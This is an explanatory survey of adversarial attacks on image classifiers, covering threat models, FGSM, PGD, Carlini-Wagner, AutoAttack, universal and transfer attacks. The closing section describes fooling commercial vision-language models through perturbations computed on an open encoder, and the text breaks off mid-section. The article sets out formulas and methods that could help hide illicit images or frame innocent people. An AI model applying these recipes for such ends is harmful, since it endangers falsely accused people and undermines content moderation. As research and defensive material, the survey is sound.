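# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: how they work, how they are used to frame people or hide illicit images, and what defends against them

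## What an image classifier decides, and what an attacker knows and can change

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Online platforms use classifiers to find pictures that break the law or the platform's rules, and face-recognition cameras use closely related programs to identify people. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a picture that makes such a program give the wrong answer, often while a person would notice little or no difference.

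A content moderation detector can miss an illicit picture, which lets it circulate, or flag an innocent one, which casts suspicion on a person who may lose an account or face a report to the authorities. An attacker may try to cause a miss (concealment) or to get an innocent picture or person flagged (false framing).

### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (or three per pixel for a colour picture). Each image in MNIST, a widely used test collection of handwritten digits, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 grey levels between 0 and 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so the values run from 0 to 1. This list is the input vector, written x.

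The classifier uses x to compute a score for each category. A neural network does this by passing the numbers in x through layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called parameters, come from training on labelled examples. A last step usually converts the scores into numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The classifier picks the category with the highest number.

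A detector with only two possible answers can use a single score, g(x), and a cut-off called the decision threshold. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) uses this design. Its detector labels an input "malicious" when g(x) is zero or more and "legitimate" when it is below zero.

Where the threshold should sit depends on what each error costs. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked this out for spam filters. Write U(decision, truth) for the value of a decision to the operator, with + for malicious and − for innocent. The filter should flag an item when

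P(+|x) / P(−|x) > [U(−,−) − U(+,−)] / [U(+,+) − U(−,+)]

The left side is the odds that the item is malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct decision is worth 1, a miss −9 and a false accusation −99. The right side is then 100/10, and the filter should flag only at odds above ten to one, a probability of about 91 per cent. If the two penalties were swapped, it should flag anything above about 9 per cent. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and the attacker can aim for whichever error the operator's choice makes easier to cause.

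The loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and training adjusts the parameters to make it small. The gradient lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss or a score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A toy detector might take two pixels and label a picture malicious when the score g = 2x₁ − 3x₂ is above zero. The gradient of this score is (2, −3). The picture (0.50, 0.30) scores 0.10, so the detector labels it malicious. Darkening the first pixel by 0.03 and brightening the second by 0.03 lowers the score to −0.05, which flips the decision even though each pixel changed by only 3 per cent of its range. Unlike training, an attack leaves the parameters fixed and changes the picture, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way of doing so.

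### The altered image and the size of the change

An adversarial example has the form x' = x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the perturbation the attacker adds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal definition in which the distance between x and x' must not exceed a limit ε, called the perturbation budget, and the classifier must get x' wrong. Some papers also require that the classifier got x right, which is sensible because otherwise its ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks.

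Distance is usually measured with a norm, which reduces the list of changes δ to one number. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. If an attacker changes four pixels by 3, −4, 0 and 1 grey levels, the L-infinity norm is 4. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a change of 3 levels in one pixel and 4 in another has an L2 norm of √(9 + 16) = 5.

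Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 4 levels gives an L-infinity norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 4 × √784 = 112. Shifting only one pixel by 112 levels makes both norms 112. An L2 limit of 112 therefore allows either a faint change everywhere or one conspicuous dot, while an L-infinity limit of 4 rules out the dot.

An attacker can cause errors with a small budget. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), shows a photograph that a standard network labels a robin with 98.23 per cent confidence. After a change of at most 4/255 per pixel, about four grey levels, the network gives a wrong label, although a person cannot see the difference.

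The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared random noise on MNIST digits with changes computed to fool a particular network. Accuracy was zero on the computed changes but 51 per cent on the noise, even though the noise was roughly sixteen times as strong and left the digits hardly readable. So a classifier that copes well with grain, blur and poor compression may still fail against a deliberate attack.

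The attacker's problem can be posed in two ways. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label. Biggio and colleagues instead fixed a maximum distance and pushed the score as far to the wrong side as that distance allowed, because an operator can defeat an example that barely crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly. In a later review, *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. The smallest change measures how sensitive a model is, but confident errors are the main concern when judging a detector's security.

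### Goal, knowledge and freedom

A claim that a classifier is "robust" is meaningful only with a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change.

The literature usually divides attackers' goals by the number of acceptable wrong answers. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds when C(x') ≠ y, meaning that the classifier C gives the altered image x' any label except the true label y. A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x') = y*, the label that the attacker chose. The difference is large with a thousand categories but disappears with two, because only one wrong answer exists. The important distinction is then between false positives and false negatives.

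The field inherited from spam and malware research a tendency to overlook attackers who want innocent content flagged. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the adversary gains nothing when the filter flags an innocent message and is not allowed to alter innocent messages. Carlini and colleagues remark that, for defenders against malware, a harmless program misread as malicious "may be uninteresting". This is a fair simplification for a spam filter, where a mistake might lose someone a newsletter, but in a system that reports people it leaves out attackers who frame someone for a crime, and the victim could go to prison.

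Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. The American standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the whole system, including the architecture and the training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters. Attackers rarely know nothing at all, and Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least that its inputs are pixels, and can guess from its purpose what sort of pictures it was trained on.

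In *Adversarial Learning*, an early study of spam filters, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows everything about the classifier, and studied how much an attacker could learn by probing it. Carlini and colleagues want defenders to make the assumption anyway, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a key. A trained model is a worse secret than a key because it is harder to replace and an outsider may be able to extract it with queries. A classifier that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but the reverse does not follow. Full knowledge is a more realistic assumption under client-side scanning, because the detector runs on the user's own device and the attacker may own that device.

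Published experiments and real attacks differ most in how much freedom the attacker has over the input image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes five degrees of this freedom.

| Degree of freedom | What the attacker has to respect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given starting image, and no difference that a person could detect | The robin with changes of 4/255 |
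| Content-preserving perturbation | A given starting image whose content must survive; visible edits are fine | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input, provided that it looks genuine to a person | A disguise that does not look like one |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the required content | A picture of a cat, no matter which cat |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Any pattern at all |

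Someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the stream past a program that compares it with the original. Gilmer and colleagues note that people do this by crude means, such as cropping the frame or filming a television screen. Viewers want the stream to get through and will accept a worse picture, so the pirate gains nothing by making the changes invisible.

Physical attacks can occur anywhere on this scale. The attacker alters an object, such as a pair of spectacle frames or a road sign, and a camera takes the picture, so the change has to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting.

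Content moderation is closer to the cases in the middle of the table than to those at the top. Someone hiding an illicit picture must keep its content recognisable but can visibly damage the image. To frame an innocent person, an attacker needs a picture that looks harmless, and may be able to choose which one to use. Laboratory tests in which the attacker gets a random image and can make only invisible changes are therefore likely to understate both threats.

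The little field evidence available points the same way. NIST reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing any optimal change. Because the sample included only uncertain cases, it would have missed any attack that made the classifier confidently label a phishing page harmless. NIST also reports that the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of other people.

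Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend their use in research because they are precise enough to test. Results within these limits are better evidence of weakness than of safety, because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, while one that withstands them may still misclassify a cropped or rotated image.

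### Counting successes

The experiments repeatedly use two measures. Attack success rate is the share of images the system handled as intended before the attack on which the attack changes the decision as the attacker wanted. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images and an attack flips 720 of those 900, the attack success rate is 80 per cent and robust accuracy is 180 out of 1,000, or 18 per cent.

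Robust accuracy is measured against the strongest attack tried, because finding the true worst case usually takes too much computation. Every published figure is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower. Random testing is no substitute for a strong attack, because it can miss rare faults that an adversary would search for deliberately. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault.

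Testing a classifier at a single attack budget can also mislead. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against increasing attack strength, because the classifier that does best on untouched images may be the first to fail as attacks get stronger. A success rate also means little unless the threshold is known, since a detector can catch every attack by flagging everything. When Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, they therefore held false alarms at 0.5 per cent. At that setting, adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector, the simplest type. On a service that checks ten million innocent images, the same false alarm rate would produce 50,000 false alarms without any attack.

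### From spam filters to neural networks

Adversarial attacks on classifiers predate 2014, when neural networks for images became the main focus of research. Many accounts date the subject to that year, but Biggio and Roli rightly disagree. By 2004, as Dalvi and colleagues described, spammers were padding their e-mails with words typical of legitimate mail and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. The filters of the time mostly added up a weight for each word, so a few well-chosen changes could alter the filter's decision.

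Non-linear models can also be evaded, although some researchers hoped that their greater complexity would make them safe. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 study of PDF malware in which Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive evasion worked on only 0.025 per cent of malicious files, but that attack suited linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues found that an attacker could evade non-linear models by following the gradient of the model itself. They also made a classifier label a handwritten "3" as a "7" by changing the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, a fortieth of the combined range of its 784 pixels.

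In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues independently developed a similar method while studying what image networks had learned, rather than working on security. For every sample they tried, they found changes hardly perceptible to a person that altered the network's answer, and they coined the term "adversarial examples".

### Judging new pictures and recognising known ones

Spam filtering was also an early use of the two kinds of system that moderation relies on, signature matching and trained classifiers. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where word filters could not read it. According to Biggio and Roli, defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracted the text. After spammers added random noise to the images, defenders trained classifiers on general visual features, which could catch spam images that nobody had catalogued.

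A signature system of this kind matches new uploads against a list of short codes, each computed from a picture that someone has already identified. It checks whether an upload's code is on the list or close to one that is. The main tool is the perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking pictures similar codes. A matching system cannot find a picture that is missing from its list, however plainly illegal it is. A classifier can find such a picture because it sorts pictures by their resemblance to a category, but for the same reason it can be wrong about a picture unrelated to any known case.

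To fool a classifier, an attacker has to move a picture's score across a threshold, but to fool a matching system he has to move the picture's code, either away from the listed one to conceal the picture or towards a listed one to frame someone. If a classifier wrongly flags a picture as looking like illicit material, a reviewer can dispute that by looking at it. A false match identifies the picture as a particular item that somebody has already judged illegal, so a person who trusts the list may see no reason to look.

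## White-box attacks: computing the change from the model's gradients

An attacker who has a copy of a classifier can calculate how each pixel affects its score instead of guessing which changes will fool it. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products.

### Many small changes in one direction

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001, and that the detector flags any picture with a score above zero. A certain picture scores 1.0. The attacker may change each value by at most 2/255, or two grey levels, which a person would not notice. He lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. One such change moves the score by only about 0.000008,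 but all of them push the same way, and together they lower it by

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

The score falls to −0.18 and the detector passes the picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues' general formula for the largest possible shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the change per value, m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of values. The limit on the change to each value stays the same as images get larger, but the shift grows with n. An MNIST digit has only 784 values, so weights of the same size would allow a shift of 0.006.

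Random noise of equal strength has very little effect, because its pushes on the score in each direction mostly cancel. If every weight in the example had a size of 0.001, random changes of 2/255 would typically move the score by about 0.003, nearly 400 times less than the chosen changes would. This also helps explain why heavy noise did less harm than faint computed changes in the experiment by Szegedy's group.

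### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but its gradient serves as a local substitute. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as if it were linear around the original image:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's parameters, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value in the image moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t computes the loss for t instead and subtracts the step. The same kind of step fooled the two-pixel toy detector in the previous section. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure that computes gradients in training.

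For a linear classifier the method is exact, since no other change within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow's group used it to raise the error rate of a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25. A more complex network, tested on the full set of digits, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Changing pixels by a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. Much smaller changes are needed for photographs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the group changed the answer of a network called GoogLeNet with an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

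A single step is crude because the gradient describes the network only near the starting image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM caused error rates of 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet for budgets between 2 and 32 grey levels. Increasing the budget sixteenfold therefore changed the error rate by at most six percentage points.

### Taking many steps

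The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new image, and repeat. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this with the rule

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where L is the loss, α is the size of one step and Π is a projection, which returns the image to the permitted range after each step. Under an L-infinity limit the projection is simple clipping. If a pixel starts at grey level 100, the budget is 8 and a step takes the pixel to 110, the projection sets it back to 108. FGSM is the special case with one step of full size.

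Repeating the step matters most when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared single and repeated sign steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A single step always worked when any wrong label counted as success. When the attack had to produce a wrong label chosen at random, a single step succeeded on 2 per cent of the images, however large the step was, and repeated steps succeeded on 99 per cent. An attacker who wants a camera to mistake him for a particular person also has to produce a specific label.

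Repeated sign steps were already in use when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They added random starting points within the budget and wrote attack and defence as one problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change δ that increases the loss the most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing model parameters that keep this maximum loss small.

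The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so an attack that climbs from one starting point could easily get stuck on a low one. To test this, Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten categories). The runs ended on peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. The group conjectured from this that no other attack that relies on gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand them all. They conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

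### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner, like Szegedy's group, had instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term is the size of the change under the chosen norm, and f measures how far the classifier is from labeling the image as t. The constant c balances the two. If c is too small, the search barely changes the image, and if it is too large, the search reaches the target but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore try a series of values, narrowing in on the smallest c that works.

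Their main contribution is the choice of f:

f(x') = max( max{Z(x')ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x')ₜ , −κ )

The Z values, called logits, are the network's raw scores before the last step (the softmax) turns them into probabilities. If the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 9, f equals 5. It reaches zero when the two logits are equal. Setting κ to 3 makes the search continue until the target's logit is 3 higher than any other. The classifier then makes the error with more confidence, which matters against a real detector.

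In tests on MNIST digits, a version of this formula that used the final probabilities succeeded for only 18 per cent of the hardest target labels, while the version with logits always succeeded. The version with probabilities did worse because the probability of a wrong label hardly changes near the original image. Carlini and Wagner measured the average gradient of one loss they rejected and found that it was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the adversarial one, so no single value of c works well at both.

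To keep every pixel within the valid range, they write the new pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and search over w without restriction. They also round the result to whole grey levels. Most earlier work had neglected this step, which matters because rounding can destroy a very small perturbation.

On ImageNet, the L-infinity version of the attack made the classifier assign a randomly chosen label to every image. The limit on the change to any pixel averaged 0.006, or about one and a half grey levels, whereas repeated sign steps had needed 0.01. Another version changes as few pixels as possible, and on average it altered 410 of an image's 89,401 pixels, less than half a per cent. The attack is often 10 to 100 times slower than its predecessors, but it still takes a few minutes per image at most. It also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which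 had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent, largely by making gradients vanish.

### AutoAttack and the problem of weak tests

Anyone running PGD must choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes a fragile classifier look robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove these choices.

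Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. It therefore searches widely at first and more finely later.

They also replaced the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Take three logits of 10, 8 and 3, with the correct label first. The softmax gives the correct label a probability of 88 per cent, and the gradient is informative. Multiply all three logits by 100 and the decision stays the same for every image, but the probability is now so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and reports that the classifier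 is safe. The logit difference that Carlini and Wagner used still works here, though it too depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein divide it by another difference:

DLR = −( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

In this difference of logits ratio, z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the ratio is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 3) ≈ −0.29 both before and after the multiplication.

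AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of these two losses and adds two older attacks. FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary. Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks from published papers, excluding those that make random choices while classifying. For all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Results for three CIFAR-10 networks, from the groups of Mądry, Pang and Xiao, show why a single attack is not enough. The table gives their robust accuracy in per cent at a budget of about 8/255, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

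| Network | Developers' figure | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The cross-entropy attack almost never succeeded against Pang's network, while two other attacks succeeded on every image. FAB never succeeded against Xiao's network, where random search did better than any gradient method. Mądry's network lost only three points, so his group's conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for their own network but badly for some others.

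Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and an adaptive attack designed against a particular defence may do better. Anyone testing a moderation detector with only two categories also has to replace AutoAttack's DLR loss, which needs at least three categories, or four in the targeted variant that AutoAttack normally runs.

### One change for many images

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues instead computed a single perturbation v that changes the label of most pictures. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current v doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm adds to v the smallest extra change that takes the image across the decision boundary, then projects v back to within the size limit.

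Perturbations computed from 10,000 images, and limited to a change of 10 grey levels, changed the answers of six networks on 77.8 to 93.7 per cent of 50,000 ImageNet photographs that were not used in the computation. These rates include pictures that the network had already misclassified, so they are not quite attack success rates. The attacker also does not choose the new label, and most altered pictures were assigned to a few dominant categories. Only one person needs access to the model, because others can add the finished perturbation to their own pictures without computing their own.

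### Why such small changes work

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too much like the linear detector above, whereas Szegedy's group had suspected that they lie in odd pockets created by the networks' extreme non-linearity. Goodfellow's group pointed out that designers favour nearly linear components because these are easier to train, and that linear models have adversarial examples too. Carlini and Wagner found further support for the linear explanation. As they moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, the target class's logit rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9.

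*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more strictly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and follow a different linear rule in each. The paper found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The linear account is therefore not literally true, since it would require both images to share a region. A looser version, in which many small effects add up along a roughly straight path, is still compatible with this, because the network's output can rise steadily even if its slope changes slightly from region to region.

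The arithmetic leaves out how scores change with image size. If scores grew in proportion to it, a shift of 1.18 would have to reverse a score much higher than 1.0, and the attacker would gain nothing from the extra pixels. Linearity also doesn't explain why training gives weight to patterns that people cannot see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If each image has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

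An invented example shows why a classifier would rely on a faint property. Suppose that a visible property averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a faint property averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both follow bell curves, a classifier using only the visible property is right 84 per cent of the time, and one using only the faint property is right 99.4 per cent of the time. The most accurate classifier uses both and weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which makes the weights 1 and 125. A typical picture from the positive category scores 1 × 1 + 125 × 0.05 = 7.25. An attacker who lowers the faint property by 0.1 reduces the score to −5.25, which moves the picture into the negative category without changing the visible property.

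Ilyas's group tested the idea by training a network on pictures that appear to have the wrong labels. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another category, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as that category, and labelled the altered image to match. A picture of a dog, for example, could be labelled "cat" even though it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

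With the wrong categories picked at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harder version, every category had a fixed replacement, so that all dogs, for example, became cats. A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would call every dog in the test a cat and get everything wrong, but the new network still got 43.7 per cent right. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were 87.9 per cent with random categories and 64.4 per cent with fixed replacements. The perturbations must therefore contain real information about the categories, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they exploit only accidental faults in one network.

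In the version with random categories, a little of the accuracy may come from ordinary visible features, because the perturbations can carry traces of them. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found it small. It cannot explain the accuracy in the harder version, where visible features suggest the wrong category. Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

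Researchers also disagree about what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small, distinctive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary features, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

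Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often perturbations exploit real features of the data and how often they exploit bugs in a single network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points, which should respond to the first kind of perturbation but not the second. In PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share at very small perturbation budgets, and features dominated at larger ones.

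The difference affects whether an attack survives edits to the image. Crawford's group applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to altered images. Ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255 kept the attacker's label 95 per cent of the time. Of the examples built to exploit bugs, 4 per cent kept it and 86 per cent returned to the correct label. The network had seen the same kinds of edit in training, so these figures may not hold on every platform that resizes or crops uploads. Still, an attacker who expects such edits has good reason to use a larger budget.

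Crawford and colleagues also cast doubt on a companion experiment by Ilyas's group, which rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ilyas's group reported that ordinary training on these images produced good robust accuracy. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained this way reached 2.0 per cent robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for one trained directly on adversarial examples. Their measurements indicate that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features. They did reproduce the result of training on mislabelled pictures, which remains the best evidence for the feature account.

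Other theories explain adversarial examples by the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose that each of the 150,528 values in an image independently followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a classifier got 1 per cent of images wrong. By a theorem known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all images would then lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of a misclassified image, whatever the shape of the region of errors. A typical image lies about 388 from the centre, so a change of 0.6 per cent of that distance is enough. According to these theories, any classifier that makes occasional mistakes has adversarial examples close to almost every image.

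Real photographs do not follow such a distribution, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and Ilyas and colleagues object that theories of this kind often fail to match what happens in practice. The figures of 2.0 and 61.6 per cent support this objection, since both networks take images with the same number of pixels. The number of dimensions may make adversarial examples possible, but it cannot explain why one network is so much more vulnerable than another, which depends on what each network has learned.

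### When an attacker really has the model

Gradient attacks need the model's parameters, which an attacker can download if the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published them. In research, Carlini and Wagner attacked a ready-made ImageNet network, and Croce and Hein used the original networks wherever the developers had released or supplied them. A company that builds its detector on a public model and retrains only the last layers keeps only those layers secret.

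Attackers can get similar access to a model that runs on users' own devices, as in client-side scanning. The developer can encrypt the model file, but the device has to decrypt the parameters to use them, so a skilled owner can often recover them. The attacker can then test any number of altered pictures on his own copy without the operator seeing the attempts.

Outsiders have no access to the gradients of a classifier that stays on the company's servers, unless someone leaks it. The company does have access, so it can run these attacks on its own detector before anyone else tries. Secrecy doesn't fully prevent gradient attacks, though. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker who can only send pictures and read the answers can train a substitute classifier and compute the gradients on that.

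## Transfer attacks: preparing the change on a substitute model

Attackers who cannot obtain a classifier can often use a similar model instead. In a transfer attack, they compute the perturbation on this substitute model, whose gradients they can read, and send the altered image to the target. The attack works when both models make the same mistake, which happens often even when different companies built them.

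### Why two models share a mistake

The linear detector from the previous section shows how little the models need to have in common. It adds up 150,528 weighted values and gives the picture a score of 1.0. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.001, an attacker who knows the weights needs to change each value by about 1.7 grey levels to bring the score to zero.

Without the target's weights, the attacker uses a substitute model whose weights have the same sign as the target's for 60 per cent of the pixel values. He pushes every value in the direction that lowers the substitute's score. On the target, 60 per cent of those pushes lower the score and 40 per cent raise it, so a fifth of the full effect remains. He can make up for this by changing each value five times as much, by about 8.5 grey levels. At 50 per cent agreement the pushes cancel and the substitute is useless, but any agreement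 above that makes it useful. Published transfer attacks mostly allow changes of 8 to 16 grey levels, far more than a white-box attack needs.

Real networks agree more often than chance because they learn from pictures of the same world. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks rely on faint patterns that are truly correlated with a category, two separately trained networks will tend to learn some of the same patterns, and a perturbation that imitates those patterns will fool both.

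Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured how alike two models are on the inside. They fed the same 1,000 pictures to both and recorded the numbers that each layer produced, which gives one table per layer with a row for every picture. After centring the columns of two such tables X and Y, they computed

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This measure, centred kernel alignment, equals 1 when both layers arrange the pictures in the same pattern, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 when the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated. In some pairs of models, the closest match lay a few layers before the end and not at the final output, where most earlier attacks had aimed. Nie and colleagues concede that similarity of this kind does not guarantee that an attack will carry over.

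### Finding or training a substitute

Early attackers trained their own substitutes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017) describes sending synthetic pictures to the target and training a substitute on the labels it returned. The researchers tested this on handwritten-digit classifiers that MetaMind, Amazon and Google had trained and hosted for them. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled about 84 per cent of the altered digits, Amazon's about 96 per cent and Google's about 89 per cent. Digits are an easy case, with ten categories and simple shapes, and the researchers could send the target as many pictures as they needed.

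In the same year, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested transfer on large photographs in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Changes meant to cause any wrong answer transferred easily between networks, but those meant to cause a chosen wrong answer almost never did until the group computed them on several networks at once. With that method they fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know.

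Today an attacker seldom has to train a substitute model, because developers have published powerful image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content, so pictures of similar things get similar lists. The best known encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. Chatbots that can answer questions about a picture, called vision-language models, run the picture through an encoder and pass the output to a language model.

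The attacker picks an innocent-looking source picture x and a target picture t that shows what he wants the model to see. He then looks for the change δ that solves

maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ), with no value of δ larger than ε

where f is the open encoder and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Any gradient method from the previous section can do the search. Finally he shows x + δ to the commercial model and asks what is in the picture.

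### What helps a perturbation carry over

A perturbation that fits one substitute too closely exploits that model's peculiarities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that matching the whole source picture to the whole target picture produced the highest similarity on the substitutes but the lowest success on the commercial models.

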